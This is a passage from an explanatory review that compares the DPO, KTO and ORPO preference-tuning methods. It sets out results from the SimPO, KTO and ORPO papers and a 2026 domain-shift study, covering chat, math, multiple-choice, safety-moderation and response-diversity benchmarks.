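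### Chat, with every method tuned

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) make a broader comparison in *SimPO*. They wanted to show that their own method was better than the rest, but they had no stake in how DPO, KTO and ORPO ranked against each other. Niklas Muennighoff, one of KTO's inventors, advised them on training KTO models.

The SimPO paper compared the methods on Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, using two versions of each. The base version was trained with SFT on UltraChat and then on UltraFeedback's preference pairs. The instruct version started from the developer's released chat model, which wrote five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. PairRM, a small ranking model, chose the best and worst of the five, so each model learned from its own text.

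Meng and colleagues trained every model for one epoch and tried four learning rates for each method, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. They also tried three values of β for DPO and KTO, and four values of λ for ORPO. If they ran every combination, that made 12 runs each for DPO and KTO, 16 for ORPO and 48 for SimPO.

With the length correction on AlpacaEval 2, DPO beat both methods on all four models. The table shows its lead in percentage points.

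| | DPO's lead over KTO | DPO's lead over ORPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Mistral, instruct | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3, base | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3, instruct | 7.2 | 11.8 |

The leads on Mistral are small enough to be noise, but those on Llama-3 are too large for that, particularly for the instruct version, where DPO scored 40.3%, KTO 33.1% and ORPO 28.5%. DPO also led on Arena-Hard in every case except Mistral's instruct version, where ORPO scored 20.8%, KTO 17.9% and DPO 16.3%. The methods' MT-Bench scores were close, as is usual for that benchmark.

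A few choices favoured DPO. For the Llama-3 base model, Meng and colleagues picked the sampling temperature that worked best with DPO and used it for every method. They also started ORPO from the SFT models, which they report worked better than starting from the pretrained models. But with learning rates this low, ORPO could hardly have made up for a missing SFT stage in one epoch.

SimPO scored 3.8 to 6.4 points higher than DPO on all four models. Some of that lead may come from its larger search.

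### The same model in different hands

The next table lists results on the tests that more than one group used, with AlpacaEval 2 scores before length correction. "Start" means the released chat model without further training for the instruct models, and the SFT model for the others. The groups used different prompts and judges, so only scores in the same row are directly comparable.

| Test | Run by | Model | Start | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
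|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Hong and colleagues (ORPO's inventors) | Phi-2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | – | 6.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Ethayarajh and colleagues (KTO's inventors) | Mistral, base | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Meng and colleagues | Mistral, base | 6.2 | 12.5 | 9.1 | 12.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Meng and colleagues | Mistral, instruct | 14.7 | 24.9 | 23.6 | 24.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Meng and colleagues | Llama-3, base | 4.6 | 15.5 | 12.4 | 10.6 |
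| AlpacaEval 2 | Meng and colleagues | Llama-3, instruct | 25.3 | 37.9 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| GSM8K | Ethayarajh and colleagues | Mistral, base | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 36.5 |
| GSM8K | Meng and colleagues | Mistral, base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 38.5 | 42.2 |
| GSM8K | Meng and colleagues | Mistral, instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 38.8 | 36.9 |
| GSM8K | Meng and colleagues | Llama-3, base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
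| GSM8K | Meng and colleagues | Llama-3, instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 57.0 | 64.6 |

Two groups trained the Mistral base model on the same data, starting from SFT models that scored 6.4 and 6.2 on AlpacaEval 2, but ranked KTO differently. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO did much better than DPO, and that ORPO came last. Meng and colleagues ranked DPO first, ORPO just behind it, and KTO last.

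Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute KTO's success on UltraFeedback to its greater tolerance of the noise and contradictions in GPT-4's labels. But Meng and colleagues trained on the same labels, so this tolerance can't fully explain the success. The two groups used different batch sizes (32 and 128) and different optimizers, and only Meng and colleagues tuned each method separately.

On the Mistral base model, the best AlpacaEval 2 scores from either study were 12.5% for DPO, 12.5% for KTO and 12.2% for ORPO. The judging differed slightly between the studies, so the near-tie is partly luck. Still, each method can reach about the same score on this model, and the differences within each study seem to come largely from how well the study's settings suited each method.

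The learning rates illustrate the problem. The table gives them in millionths, with the inventors' recommended or usual rate in the first row.

| | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventors' rate | 0.5 | 5 | 8 |
| Hong and colleagues | 5 | – | 8 |
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Meng and colleagues | best of 0.3 to 1 | best of 0.3 to 1 | best of 0.3 to 1 |

None of the three groups ran every method at the learning rate its inventors use. Even Meng and colleagues, who searched over learning rates, went no higher than a fifth of the rate recommended for KTO and an eighth of the rate recommended for ORPO.

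The available scores don't support the idea that a higher learning rate would have closed KTO's gap with DPO on Llama-3. At their recommended rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, Ethayarajh and colleagues got a length-controlled score of 10.6% from the Llama-3 base model with SFT and KTO, and 11.3% with KTO alone. Meng and colleagues got 14.2% from KTO at lower rates, and 18.2% from DPO. With KTO on Llama-3 Instruct, Ethayarajh and colleagues got 18.9% and Meng and colleagues got 33.1%, but this comparison is less fair because Meng and colleagues trained on the model's own responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues also chose their settings as a compromise between chat and other skills, so tuning KTO for chat alone might do better.

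### Mathematics and multiple-choice tests

DPO's lead on chat disappears on GSM8K. In tests by Meng and colleagues, DPO left Mistral Instruct's score almost unchanged but lowered the scores of the other three models, including a drop of nearly 19 points for Llama-3 Instruct. ORPO beat DPO on those three models by 11 to 20 points and raised both base models above their starting scores. KTO clearly beat DPO on two of the three and tied with it on the Llama-3 base model. On Mistral Instruct, DPO scored slightly higher than both ORPO and KTO.

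KTO beat DPO on the Mistral base model by 13.5 points in tests by Ethayarajh and colleagues and by 16.8 points in tests by Meng and colleagues. This is one of the firmer results in the literature, because the two groups agree on it even though they disagree about chat. But it may be specific to that model, since KTO and DPO differed by only 0.3 points on the Llama-3 base model.

ORPO's results differ more between the groups. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that it lowered the Mistral base model's GSM8K score by 2.5 points, while Meng and colleagues found that it raised it by 14. Only Meng and colleagues tuned ORPO, so their result is the better guide to what ORPO can do.

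Meng and colleagues think ORPO maintains its GSM8K score because the SFT part of its loss keeps the chosen solutions likely. DPO lacks this protection against likelihood displacement, which is especially harmful in mathematics because a correct and an incorrect solution may differ by a single number. They also mention other possible causes, including the choice of training data and a mismatch between the chat formats used in training and testing. None of the methods used a dataset designed for mathematics, so GSM8K mostly measures how much existing skill a model keeps after preference training.

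Meng and colleagues also ran five multiple-choice tests, covering general knowledge, science, common sense, truthfulness and the interpretation of pronouns. These hardly separate the three methods. Averaged over the five, DPO, KTO and ORPO finished within 2 points of one another on every model:

| | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 66.6 | 68.4 | 67.0 |
| Mistral, instruct | 71.1 | 71.2 | 69.9 |
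| Llama-3, base | 68.5 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| Llama-3, instruct | 69.1 | 68.2 | 67.4 |

A developer who needs a model to choose among fixed answers therefore has little reason, on this evidence, to prefer one method to another. The methods differed most on the truthfulness test, where KTO scored 56.6 on the Mistral base model, DPO 53.1 and ORPO 47.9. On the Llama-3 base model, however, ORPO scored highest on that test, so the truthfulness results show no consistent pattern either.

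### Moving to a new domain

Developers often have preference data for one kind of text and want to use the trained model on another. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested how well preference training transfers. They trained the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO. PPO and GRPO keep generating new responses during training.

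The first task trained models to summarise informal Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles. GPT-5-nano judged each summary against a human-written one. On a separate question-answering task, it agreed with human annotators 62–80% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

After training only on Reddit data, the DPO version of Llama won 89.9% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 58.1% on news, a gap of 31.8 points. The gap was 25.7 points for ORPO and 38.0 for KTO, but the KTO model had skipped SFT, so this isn't a fair comparison of the three methods. GRPO's gap was only 3.8 points. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods like DPO, which learn from a fixed dataset, specialise too much in it and transfer badly.

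The gap between win rates on Reddit posts and on news is a misleading measure of how well training on Reddit carries over to news. GRPO's gap is small because it did much worse than DPO on Reddit, winning 62.6% of comparisons. On news it won 58.8%, almost exactly the same as DPO, so DPO's training carried over well enough to match GRPO on this task. SFT alone also had a smaller gap than DPO, 23.5 points, but it won only 36.1% on news.

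Karouzos and colleagues then gave the models synthetic preference pairs from the news domain. For each article, the chosen response was a summary written by a larger teacher model, and the rejected response was the human-written summary. The table shows Llama's win rates on news.

| | SFT only | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the synthetic data | 83.4% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 82.4% |
| A tenth of it | 83.7% | 77.1% | 84.4% | 82.6% |

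KTO and ORPO beat DPO by 4 to 7 points here. But neither did meaningfully better than SFT on the teacher's summaries, so the preference part of the training added almost nothing. The test also suits this kind of data unusually well, because the pairs train the model to prefer the teacher's style to that of the human summaries, and the judge then compares the model's output with human summaries.

Changing the data had a larger effect than changing the method. With DPO, replacing the Reddit pairs with synthetic news pairs raised the win rate on news by 20 points. Synthetic Reddit pairs from the same teacher raised it by less than 5 points, so most of the benefit came from matching the domain rather than from the teacher's quality.

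On a second task, where the domain changed from engineering questions to cooking questions, the change made little difference to the win rates. One reason was that the judge didn't mark down cooking answers written in an engineering style. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style, the win rate of a DPO model trained only on engineering questions dropped from 61.5% to 57.6%.

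### Safety

KTO did best on the third task, in which models were trained on preference pairs about cybercrime and then tested on requests involving violence and physical harm. The safety score is the percentage of responses that OpenAI's moderation system did not flag. Without SFT or synthetic data, the KTO version of OLMo scored 74.5% on cybercrime and 76.5% on violence, compared with 55.2% and 58.1% for DPO.

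Karouzos and colleagues suggest that KTO may benefit from its separate desirable and undesirable labels. But they made those labels by splitting preference pairs, so KTO's training data contained no more information than DPO's.

DPO could also undo some of a model's earlier safety training. After SFT on synthetic data, OLMo had safety scores of 99.8% and 95.6%. DPO on similar data lowered them to 74.5% and 63.1%, while KTO and ORPO kept both above 95%. Llama didn't show this drop, and scored above 95% on violence with all three methods.

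These moderation scores don't measure whether a response is useful, so a model that answered every request with something irrelevant would get a perfect score. KTO's results here show that it produced less text that looks harmful, but not how helpful it remained.

### Variety in the responses

Hong and colleagues found that ORPO models gave more similar answers to a repeated prompt than DPO models did. Karouzos and colleagues found the opposite. They generated 16 summaries of each text with Llama and measured how much the meanings differed, with higher scores meaning more variety. The models trained only on Reddit data scored 0.46 with SFT, 0.32 with ORPO and 0.24 with DPO.

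The two results may not conflict, because the DPO models Hong and colleagues used had apparently learned little. Either way, ORPO's lack of a reference model doesn't by itself make its answers more uniform than DPO's.

Training on synthetic data reduced variety far more than the choice of method did, to between 0.07 and 0.08 for the methods that learn from fixed data. Karouzos and colleagues found the same sequence of stock phrases, beginning with "The article discusses", in about 10% of the summaries from a model trained this way. The sequence appeared at about the same rate in the teacher's summaries and almost never in human ones. These models had the highest win rates, since the judge saw only one summary at a time and couldn't detect repetition across summaries.

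### Use in released models and training software

Hong and colleagues released their training code and both Mistral-ORPO models, and Ethayarajh and colleagues released their code and KTO-trained models. These are research models that demonstrate a method, so they aren't evidence of how often companies use ORPO or KTO in their products.

Both methods are easy to try. Hugging Face provides a trainer for each, and KTO's inventors have extended their recommended settings to Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models. Researchers have also adapted KTO for code and diffusion language models, among other uses, as described earlier. In 2026 Karouzos and colleagues still counted DPO, KTO and ORPO among the popular methods worth comparing.
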